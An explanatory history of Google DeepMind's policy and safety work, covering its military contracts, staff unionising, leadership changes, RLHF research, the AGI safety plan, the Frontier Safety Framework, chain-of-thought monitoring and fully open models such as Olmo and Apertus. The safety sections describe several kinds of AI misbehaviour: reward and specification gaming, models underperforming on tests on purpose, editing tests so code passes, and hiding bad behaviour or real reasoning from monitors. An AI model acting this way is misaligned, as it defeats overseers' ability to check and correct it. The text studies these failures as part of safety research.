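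Gemma 4 is still useful because its largest version fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, taking up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) report in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Gemma had passed 900 million downloads by August 2026. That count may include many downloads of the same model by one developer's software.

Google has both commercial and safety reasons to keep its strongest models closed. Its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities, relies partly on controls that an open release would remove. Google has not promised to release any model after a fixed time, so it could widen the gap between its closed and open models, or stop releasing Gemma, without breaking a commitment.

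### The weapons pledge

Google published AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue.

Hassabis announced the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments on goals including national security. The new principles instead call for appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

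The 2025 principles replaced a ban on a type of product with a rule that depends on Google's judgement. Suppose an army wants software that picks out people to attack and asks an officer to approve each strike. The 2018 pledge would have ruled this out, but under the 2025 principles Google could accept the contract if it considered ten seconds of the officer's attention appropriate oversight.

Hassabis and Manyika made a serious argument. An elected government has a better claim than a technology company to decide how a country defends itself, and a democracy without good military AI could lose to a dictatorship that has it. But people in the places where the weapons are used can't vote in that government's elections. The argument supports working with democracies under some conditions, but it doesn't show that Google needed to give up every fixed limit.

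Google can still turn down military work. On 11 February 2026 it told the US government that it was leaving a Pentagon drone-swarm programme. The company officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

Two months later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified projects for "any lawful government purpose", as the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reported. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own. Google said it still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without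 appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

If Turner is right about the contract, the law was the main limit on military use of Gemini, and Congress had not passed new rules for military AI. DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a promise against military use in 2014, and Google later made a public pledge, but neither prevented the deal.

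### Protests and a union campaign

In May 2024, before Google dropped the pledge, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the 2026 Pentagon deal, according to Fortune (2026). Turner resigned after failing to get safeguards adopted internally, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

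Protest had worked better in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed the petition against Project Maven, some resigned, and Google let the contract expire. Nolan (2026) recalls that the revolt also made Google wary of other defence work. The 2026 protest was smaller, although Google was much larger. Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. When Anthropic rejected its terms, the Pentagon called the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and defence contractors to stop using its products.

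Staff in Britain therefore sought more formal influence. According to WIRED, their union campaign began in February 2025, when Google removed the weapons pledge. In spring 2026, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The vote covered only union members, so it does not show what other staff thought. Google rejected voluntary recognition in May but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service, Reuters (2026) reported.

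The talks did not produce an agreement. On 12 November, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting, puts the number of eligible staff in product-focused roles at about 1,000. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the campaign, gives 1,200. A union official accused management of treating the talks as a box-ticking exercise, and Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith. The committee had set no ballot date when the unions applied. That month, a third union, Prospect, won permission under a new law to recruit at Google's British offices, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

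The organisers want Google to withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries and to let employees refuse work on ethical grounds. Even if they win the ballot, British law would require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agreed to discuss more. According to Steinhorn, the company has already made this argument to staff. The union's power over military contracts would then come mostly from the risk of researchers striking or leaving, which matters to Google because it competes for people who are very hard to replace. A union would give employees more influence, but it would give none to the people on whom an army uses the technology.

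### Hassabis hands over the laboratory

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, without the title of chief executive. He reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app.

Hassabis told staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that the two had long discussed such a role, and that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on outside work. This explanation is plausible because Hassabis had been making his own proposals for regulating frontier AI. But Google was also under commercial pressure. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, and senior researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *Google's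 AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Google did not attribute the change to delays. No public evidence shows that Pichai forced Hassabis out.

The laboratory had little legal independence left after the autonomy talks failed. Google DeepMind is a business unit, and Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai, whereas a company's chief executive usually answers to a board that is led by the chair and can dismiss the chief executive. In their memos, Pichai and Hassabis describe the chair as an adviser and don't mention any power to stop a release.

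The change matters more for Hassabis's informal power, which had long depended on his reputation and on researchers' loyalty to him. Insiders told Reuters that he sometimes put science ahead of revenue and opposed projects that could have made money, although his allies denied that he neglected the business. He now has few direct reports. Leaders of Google's cloud business welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment, and a source with direct knowledge expected him to make Gemini more product-oriented, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026).

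This suggests that Google DeepMind will find it harder to resist Google's commercial demands, but Kavukcuoglu may defend the laboratory's priorities more firmly than the cloud executives hope. He has worked at DeepMind for 13 years and led some of its best-known research, including the team behind the Atari program. Hassabis, moreover, was not clearly a dependable check on Google. The publication limits and the Pentagon contract date from his time as chief executive, and he defended the end of the weapons pledge.

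### Discovery Loop

On the same day, Dean left Google after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. His co-founders are Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all well-known Google researchers. Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's technical co-leads (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*). Of the four founders, Pichai's memo named only Dean and Ghemawat.

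Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's main company has been since 2025. Dean told The New York Times that working outside a public company gave the team room to make decisions that might not be in its purest financial interests (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Some commentators suspected that the Pentagon contract had contributed to Dean's departure, but he gave a more general reason.

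DeepMind's founders had made a similar case to Google for years without success, but Discovery Loop could choose its structure before investors had anything to lose. Google is a founding investor and will also supply cloud computing. Both roles could give Google influence over a young company that needs a lot of money and chips.

The legal form allows Discovery Loop's directors to turn down a profitable project they consider harmful, but does not require them to. Members of the public generally can't sue if the directors choose profit. How much protection the structure gives will depend on who holds the voting shares and on the terms of Google's investment and cloud agreements. When Dean announced the company, it had no staff beyond its founders and was still looking for an office.

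## DeepMind's safety research and release rules, 2016 to 2026

DeepMind's most influential safety research was a joint project with its rival OpenAI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that programs could learn new behaviour from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Its co-authors included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. Developers now train most chatbots partly in this way. DeepMind has since written a plan for AGI safety and a set of rules for testing its models before release. Both are public, but Google decides whether a model has met the rules.

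### Learning a goal from comparisons

DeepMind's Atari program could learn because each game supplied a score, which most tasks outside games lack. To train a robot to scramble an egg, a designer would have to write a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a reward, and the robot might then find a way to earn the reward without scrambling the egg properly. But people can usually tell when an egg is well scrambled.

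Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once:

1. The agent, the program being trained, acts in its environment and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie or skips the pair.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices. Its output is the reward that the agent tries to collect.

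The reward model turns its scores into a prediction with this formula:

P(A preferred) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the total reward that the model assigns to clip A, and e is about 2.718. Suppose the model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. If the person picks B, the error is −ln(0.27), about 1.31, compared with 0.31 if the person had picked A. Training then adjusts the network to shrink the error, which lowers A's total and raises B's. If the totals move to 1.6 and 1.4, the predicted chance for A falls to 55%. Chess rating systems use the same principle to predict who will win from the gap between two players' ratings. Because people sometimes press the wrong button, the researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random, which would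 lower the 73% to 71%.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, without a hand-written reward formula. It learned from the researchers' comparisons of 900 pairs of clips, which took less than an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, agents trained with about 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents that received the true reward.

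They also used the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 paper, but hid the score from the agent. For each game, contractors read a description of one or two sentences and made about 5,500 comparisons. The agent improved on most of the games, though it often did worse than an agent that could see the score. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro it beat the agent that could see the score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to other cars before it could overtake them. Making 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, or $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

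When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which made its rallies extremely long. It was exploiting a reward model that captured only part of the aim. To prevent this, people had to keep judging the agent's behaviour as it changed.

### From backflips to chatbots

A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), added recordings of expert play. This let the agent learn games that need a lot of exploration, including Montezuma's Revenge, which DeepMind's earlier system had played poorly.

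OpenAI applied the method to language by having people compare two answers instead of two clips. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as big. ChatGPT used the same approach later that year. DeepMind trained its own chatbot, Sparrow, on human preferences but never released it to the public. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google lists human preference data among the training material.

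DeepMind had therefore helped publish a technique behind the product that caught Google unprepared in 2022. Nick Bostrom favoured sharing safety techniques unless they gave away too much else. This technique made models better behaved but also much easier to sell, so it is hard to say whether publishing it met his condition.

The method also has a basic weakness, because it rewards whatever people approve of. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. A chatbot can do something similar by giving a confident wrong answer that the person comparing answers can't check.

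In November 2017, DeepMind researchers published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, eight small puzzles in which the agent sees a reward but a hidden score records whether it behaved as its designers wanted. In one puzzle, the quickest route pushes a box into a corner from which it can't be retrieved. Another tests whether an agent will let people interrupt it, a problem that Laurent Orseau of DeepMind had analysed with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford in 2016. Two standard learning agents did badly on the hidden scores. Viktoriya Krakovna, by then at DeepMind, collected cases from other people's experiments in which agents earned rewards without doing what their designers intended. She called this "specification gaming" and had about 60 cases by 2020. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, but the arm turned the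 red block upside down instead.

### The 2025 safety plan

Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, deals with the same problem in systems far more capable than a robot arm. Shah and colleagues prepare for "Exceptional AGI", which would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

With most technologies, a developer can release a product in stages, see what goes wrong and fix it. Shah and colleagues argue that this approach is unacceptable for harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. But precautions against dangers that nobody has yet observed may be useless or even harmful. As a compromise, they propose preparing for abilities that AI could plausibly gain in the next few rounds of improvement and leaving more speculative ones for later.

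The plan identifies four areas of risk but addresses only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes, such as an AI burning out a power line that it doesn't know needs maintenance, because ordinary testing and safety engineering should make severe accidents rare. They also leave out structural risks, such as several companies each cutting their safety testing to keep up with the others, because no developer can remove these risks by fixing its own system.

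The plan rests on five assumptions:

- Developers will keep building AI in broadly the present way.
- AI progress will not stop at the human level.
- Very powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, so defences must work with current training methods and be ready at short notice.
- AI may speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up the research again.
- Abilities will not jump suddenly unless the computing power and research effort behind them do too.

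If the last assumption holds, the laboratory can test its defences on each generation of AI before building the next, but the fourth could leave it very little time to do so. Suppose AI advances noticeably each time research effort doubles, which now takes a year. If AI systems doing research shorten the doubling time to a month, each advance is no bigger, but safety researchers have a month to study it instead of a year. Shah and colleagues accept this and expect AI to take over more of the safety work. That would help only if the AI doing the work were trustworthy, which the safety work is partly meant to establish.

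To prevent **misuse**, the laboratory first tests whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the laboratory adds safeguards and has a team of testers try to break them. The testers get unusual advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. Shah and colleagues would prefer to delete the dangerous ability from the model, but say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

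The main idea for countering misalignment is "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Suppose a model writes a 10,000-line program with a security hole on line 4,112, which a human reviewer would probably miss. A second copy of the model, rewarded for finding faults, points to the line, and the reviewer has to check only that. Training can then penalise the first copy. This fails if both copies miss the same faults, or if the second learns not to report the first one's faults.

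In case the training fails, a monitoring program that uses little compute checks everything the model does and passes suspicious cases to a more capable monitor. Shah and colleagues warn against also using the monitor's results to train the model, because it might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

Finally, a developer would have to show that its system is safe. Shah and colleagues thought a developer could argue that the models of early 2025 were too weak to cause severe harm even if they tried, but expected this argument to stop working soon. After that, the developer could argue that its monitoring would catch any attempt in time. Shah and colleagues wanted to certify models by understanding their internal workings, but admitted that the field was far from being able to.

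DeepMind's researchers call the plan a research agenda with many open problems. They say governance, which the plan does not cover, is "equally if not more important" because an attacker blocked by one company's safeguards can use a competitor's model. They write that how much harm counts as severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and is for society to determine, though in practice the company has had to decide this itself.

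### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind first published its safety rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. Twelve AI developers had such policies by late 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The following account uses the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

The rules centre on Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. Each has a recommended level of security against theft of the model's weights, based on a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND.

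| Area | Critical Capability Level, in brief | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ |
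| Speeding up AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | 4 |

Google runs "early warning evaluations", which test for the abilities in the table, before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats them for a later version only if that version is substantially more capable.

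It also sets an alert threshold below each critical level. Suppose a model would reach the critical level for cyberattacks by solving 80% of a set of hacking problems, and scores usually rise by 10 points between assessments. An alert at 70% would warn the company that the next version might reach the critical level before the next assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyzes it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level, the company may raise the alert threshold instead.

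If a model reaches the critical level itself, staff must write a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the safety case.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research centre GovAI, points out that version 3.1 does not explain who can block a release or what happens if internal teams disagree. Version 2.0 had named three internal councils that might approve a response, including one on AGI safety. DeepMind's founders had once wanted people outside Google to share such decisions. OpenAI has a named committee with the power to stop a model's release.

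Several exceptions also give the company wide discretion. In judging whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google may also accept weaker security if it decides the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. And the threshold for speeding up AI research is met only after the speedup has happened, so the protections will come in time only if the alert works.

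### Changes since May 2024

The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. On 4 February 2025, the day Google dropped its pledge on weapons, Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0, which added the recommended security levels. Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) said it had also sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict control.

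Version 3.1, of April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. One concerns weapons, and the other concerns a model that understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. A model that reaches this second level gets regular checks, which also cover risky uses inside Google. This was an improvement on version 3.0, whose approach to misalignment was exploratory, with no explicit rule for when the risk was acceptable.

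The GovAI reviewer also welcomed the earlier warnings and the stronger security against insiders, but found the definition of the second level "notably vague". The framework also does not define the boundary between significant and severe harm.

### Gemini 3 Pro goes through the tests

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies version 3.0 of the framework to Gemini 3 Pro, which the company released in November 2025. It concludes that the model reached none of the critical levels and was acceptable to release.

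Gemini 3 Pro came closest to a dangerous level of capability in cyberattacks. To define dangerous help, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers. For example, if an attack costs $1 million, including $300,000 to find a way in, a model that does that part for a tenth of the price cuts the total to $730,000. The testers then gave Gemini 3 Pro hacking problems at the level of an experienced professional. It solved 11 of the 12 hard problems in the first set but did not solve any of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. It met the alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it, so the company kept its safeguards in place.

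The result on weapons is harder to interpret. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and at first the company could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did better than that model on a set of biology questions, especially those about cloning DNA, but did not set off the alert. Between the two evaluations, the company had switched from looking mainly at a model's abilities to estimating the extra harm it would do in the real world.

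There were good reasons for the change. Being able to answer biology questions doesn't mean being able to do the laboratory work, and experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time by summarising public information. The company also looked at early results from an outside trial in which novices did laboratory work with the help of AI. But it changed the threshold for the warning after the warning had already been triggered, and outsiders don't have the evidence to check whether the new threshold is right.

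For misalignment, the company used the tests in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, on the reasoning that a model can't secretly work against its developer unless it can figure out its situation and get around oversight. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Low scores are reassuring only if the model is trying to succeed, and a more capable model might notice that it is being tested and fail on purpose.

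Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, addresses that possibility in its assessment of weapons risks. It also covers monitoring the model for misbehaviour and a "trusted access" programme called Fairwind. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to a wider audience. Another model followed two weeks later. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) advertised it for its abilities in cybersecurity, the area in which Gemini 3 Pro had come closest to a critical level.

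### A late model card

Tests protect the public better if outsiders can see the results when a model comes out. Developers usually publish them in a model card, a short document that describes the model's training, performance and limits. Google researchers proposed model cards in 2018.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. A six-page card followed on 16 April, but it had no results for dangerous abilities and no mention of the Frontier Safety Framework. Google added both on 28 April, nearly five weeks after the release. The added results showed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

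Google said it had not yet published a model card because the release was "experimental", and that it would publish one when the model became generally available. It also said it had already tested the model for safety. A small trial might have justified the delay, but within days Google had opened the model to everyone who used the Gemini app, where a hacker could get the same help from it as from a finished model.

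In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking a promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies had agreed to be open about how they assess severe risks and what part outsiders play. Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It also said that the institute had received the model only after the public release. The institute's tests therefore could not have informed the decision to release it. The Seoul text set no deadline for publication, so Google could argue that it had not broken the agreement's literal terms.

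The framework still sets no deadline for the company to publish results. Since January 2026, however, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the role of outside evaluators, by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

### Outside grades and outside testers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. These are the overall grades for three companies in its first three editions:

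| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C | D+ | D+ |
| July 2025 | C+ | C | C− |
| December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C |

In both 2025 editions of the index, no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is smarter than people. Google DeepMind said in response to the July edition that the index did not account for all of the company's safety work. After the December edition, the company said it would keep improving safety and governance as its models became more capable.

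The first reply is partly right, because the panel depends heavily on what companies disclose and may give a low grade to a laboratory that does good work in private. But a company that wants credit for private safety work can let someone verify it. The institute also campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, which is relevant when reading its grades.

Google gives some outsiders access to its models. When it launched Gemini 3, it said that it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and that Apollo Research, a safety firm, and others had independently assessed the model. In December 2025, Google agreed to share more of its models, data and ideas with the institute.

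Gemini 3 Pro's outside testers chose their own methods. Those studying chemical and biological risks found that the model could save trained people time but gave untrained people little help and sometimes made them do worse. Those studying nuclear and radiological risks rated its potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades. The testers used a similar earlier version because Google judged that the final one was not materially more capable. Google considered their findings when deciding whether to release the model, but the testers could not stop the release.

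Under version 3.1, Google will involve outside experts "as needed". The GovAI reviewer objects that this leaves open when the experts will be involved and what information they will get, and notes that Anthropic has promised outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

### The case for readable reasoning

Many current models write out a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before they answer or act. These steps are some of the best evidence of what a model is doing or about to do. For example, a model asked to fix some code so that it passes a test might write that it would be easier to edit the test. A monitor that reads this can step in before the model edits the test.

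In July 2025, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations asked developers to preserve their ability to monitor the reasoning that models write out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model can do only so much calculation for each token, so on a hard problem it has to use the text as working memory. Monitors can therefore read some of its reasoning. But training that rewards only the final answer may push models towards shorthand that people can't follow, and future models may reason in numbers that people can't read. Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to measure how well monitors can follow their models' reasoning and to publish the results.

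The issue became urgent in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Safety researchers said the model did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) described a trade-off in which models may be getting safer but harder to monitor.

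That month, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two of Google DeepMind's leading safety researchers, published *The case for reasoning transparency* through the new DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, they saw a worrying decline in Astra's transparency. They argued that competition weakens companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable and that regulation could help. They thought developers could keep making models more capable as long as they designed transparency in from the start.

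Google's researchers benefit from criticising a competitor's flagship model, but Shah and Dragan had both put their names to the 2025 paper long before Astra. Their point about competition is also sound. If a model can reason faster without writing its thoughts down, a company that insists on readable text gives up speed for a benefit that goes mostly to the public.

A regulator would need a way to measure how readable a model's reasoning is. It could, for example, require developers to set up 200 situations that tempt a model to cheat, and report how often a monitor detects the cheating by reading the model's reasoning. If the monitor caught 180 cases with the old model and only 120 with the new one, everyone could see the decline. The test would not show whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning, because a model could in principle write an innocent account while working towards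 something else, though that is harder on problems where it needs the text to think.

The problem now seems broader than complaints about one model. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the systems the institute tests before release.

Google has not committed to following its researchers' advice. The DeepMind Institute states that its essays are not Google's official view. The Frontier Safety Framework lists chain-of-thought monitoring as one possible safeguard, including for risky uses inside the company, but does not commit Google to keeping the reasoning readable. Google could release a model with unreadable reasoning without breaking its own rules, as long as its governance function judged the remaining safeguards adequate.

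## 2023 to 2026: fully open models and training across scattered computers

EleutherAI and BigScience showed that people outside the big companies could build large language models, but they relied on borrowed chips and short-lived grants. Two kinds of project have since tried to sustain this work. Ai2 in Seattle and the Swiss AI Initiative have paid staff and large computers, and they publish nearly everything an outsider would need to rebuild their models. Other groups have tried to train models without a supercomputer by linking machines in different countries over the internet. But most people who download a language model choose an open-weight model from a company, often a Chinese one.

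### Ai2 and Olmo

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2014 as a non-profit. It aims to "build breakthrough AI to solve the world's biggest problems". Its main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions. Since 2025 Ai2 has also had an award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia.

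Ai2 released its first Olmo language model in February 2024. Olmo 3 came out in November 2025 in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a release that covers every stage of the work:

- the finished models and the checkpoints saved along the way;
- the roughly 6 trillion tokens of text used in the main stage of training, and the pool of 9 trillion from which Ai2 selected them;
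- the data and code for the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions and reason step by step; and
- the training logs and the software for cleaning text and running tests.

The pool lets other researchers try a different selection. Few could afford to repeat the whole run, so Ai2 also published a sample of 150 billion tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on that sample takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹¹ = 9 × 10²⁰ operations. One Nvidia H100 chip, working at 40% of its top speed, would need about 625 hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $1,250, which a doctoral student could afford.

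Researchers with access to the training data can also answer questions that they could not answer from open weights alone. In 2025, researchers found that some of Alibaba's Qwen models got better at mathematics when reinforcement learning rewarded them at random. One possible reason, according to Ettinger and colleagues, is that the models had seen the test questions in training, but nobody outside Alibaba can check. Ettinger and colleagues built a version of Olmo 3 for such experiments and removed any overlap between its reinforcement learning problems and the earlier training text. Yuan He, then at Oxford, used Olmo to study how the number of times a name appears in the training text affects which facts a model recognises. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) quotes him as saying that only a fully open model made the work possible.

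### How good is Olmo 3?

Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter article by one of the model's developers, argues that fully open models have to be competitive, not just copies of models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Ettinger and colleagues tested an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, against other downloadable models, including K2-V2 from LLM360, a project led from a university in Abu Dhabi. Scores are percentages.

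| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think (32B) | K2-V2 (70B) | Apertus (70B) | Qwen 3 (32B) | Gemma 3 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Fully open | Fully open | Fully open | Open-weight | Open-weight |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.3 | 0.1 | 70.9 | 22.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 78.4 | 9.7 | 90.2 | 39.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 74.6 |
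| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 64.0 | 27.9 | 67.3 | 45.0 |

Olmo roughly matches Qwen 3, a model of the same size, in mathematics and trails it in science, although Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about six times as much text. Ettinger and colleagues call Olmo 3.1 the strongest fully open reasoning model. That is fair among models of its size, but K2-V2, which is more than twice as big, scores higher on knowledge. The mathematics and programming tests put Apertus at a disadvantage because they heavily reward reasoning at length before answering, which its first version did not do. But Apertus also did badly on the science questions, where guessing among four answers would score 25%.

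Closed models were well ahead of all of these. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in the same month as Olmo 3, scored 95.0% on the same mathematics competition and 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the science test.

Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 1,024 H100 chips, and 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first Think version. At $2 an hour for each chip, that comes to $2.75 million, excluding salaries and most of the earlier experiments. Ai2 has since estimated that exploratory work can take up 82% of the computing in a training effort. If that share held for Olmo 3, the total cost of chips would be about $15 million. Ai2 also uses this estimate to argue that openness saves money across the field, because when a laboratory publishes its failed experiments, others don't have to pay to repeat them.

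### Apertus

Apertus (Latin for "open") comes from two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first version appeared in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that about 40% of the training text was not in English and that they trained both models on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. BLOOM had covered 46 human languages. The team published the weights, checkpoints, code and scripts for rebuilding the training data.

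Apertus has much stricter data rules than EleutherAI had for the Pile. Many websites have a robots.txt file that lists which automated visitors, called crawlers, may copy their pages. The Apertus team recorded these files in January 2025 and also applied them to text from earlier years. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2016 are excluded too. The rule doesn't exclude copies of those articles on other people's sites, and it allows text from sites that stated no preference.

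The researchers also tried to stop the model from reproducing its training text word for word. Ordinary training corrects the model's prediction of every token. The "Goldfish" method skips this correction for a small share of tokens, so the model never learns the exact next token at those points and departs from the original text when reproducing a passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages repeated 128 times in training.

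Releasing a model openly makes it harder to honour later requests to delete personal data. If a man asks the developers to delete his home address, they can remove it from the training data and train the model again, but they can't change the copies people already have. The Swiss AI Initiative's information page for the model, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, promises new weights at least twice a year and advises users to replace theirs every six months.

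Version 1.5 came out in July 2026. It can take in images and sound and can reason before it answers. The team continued training the old models, adding 4 trillion tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger. The licence is Apache 2.0, as for Gemma 4, but people who download the weights must also accept a usage policy and share their contact details. According to the information page at release, performance was comparable to that of similar-sized models. The benchmark results, intermediate checkpoints and technical report were still to come, so users initially had to take that claim on trust, even though the developers had promised full transparency.

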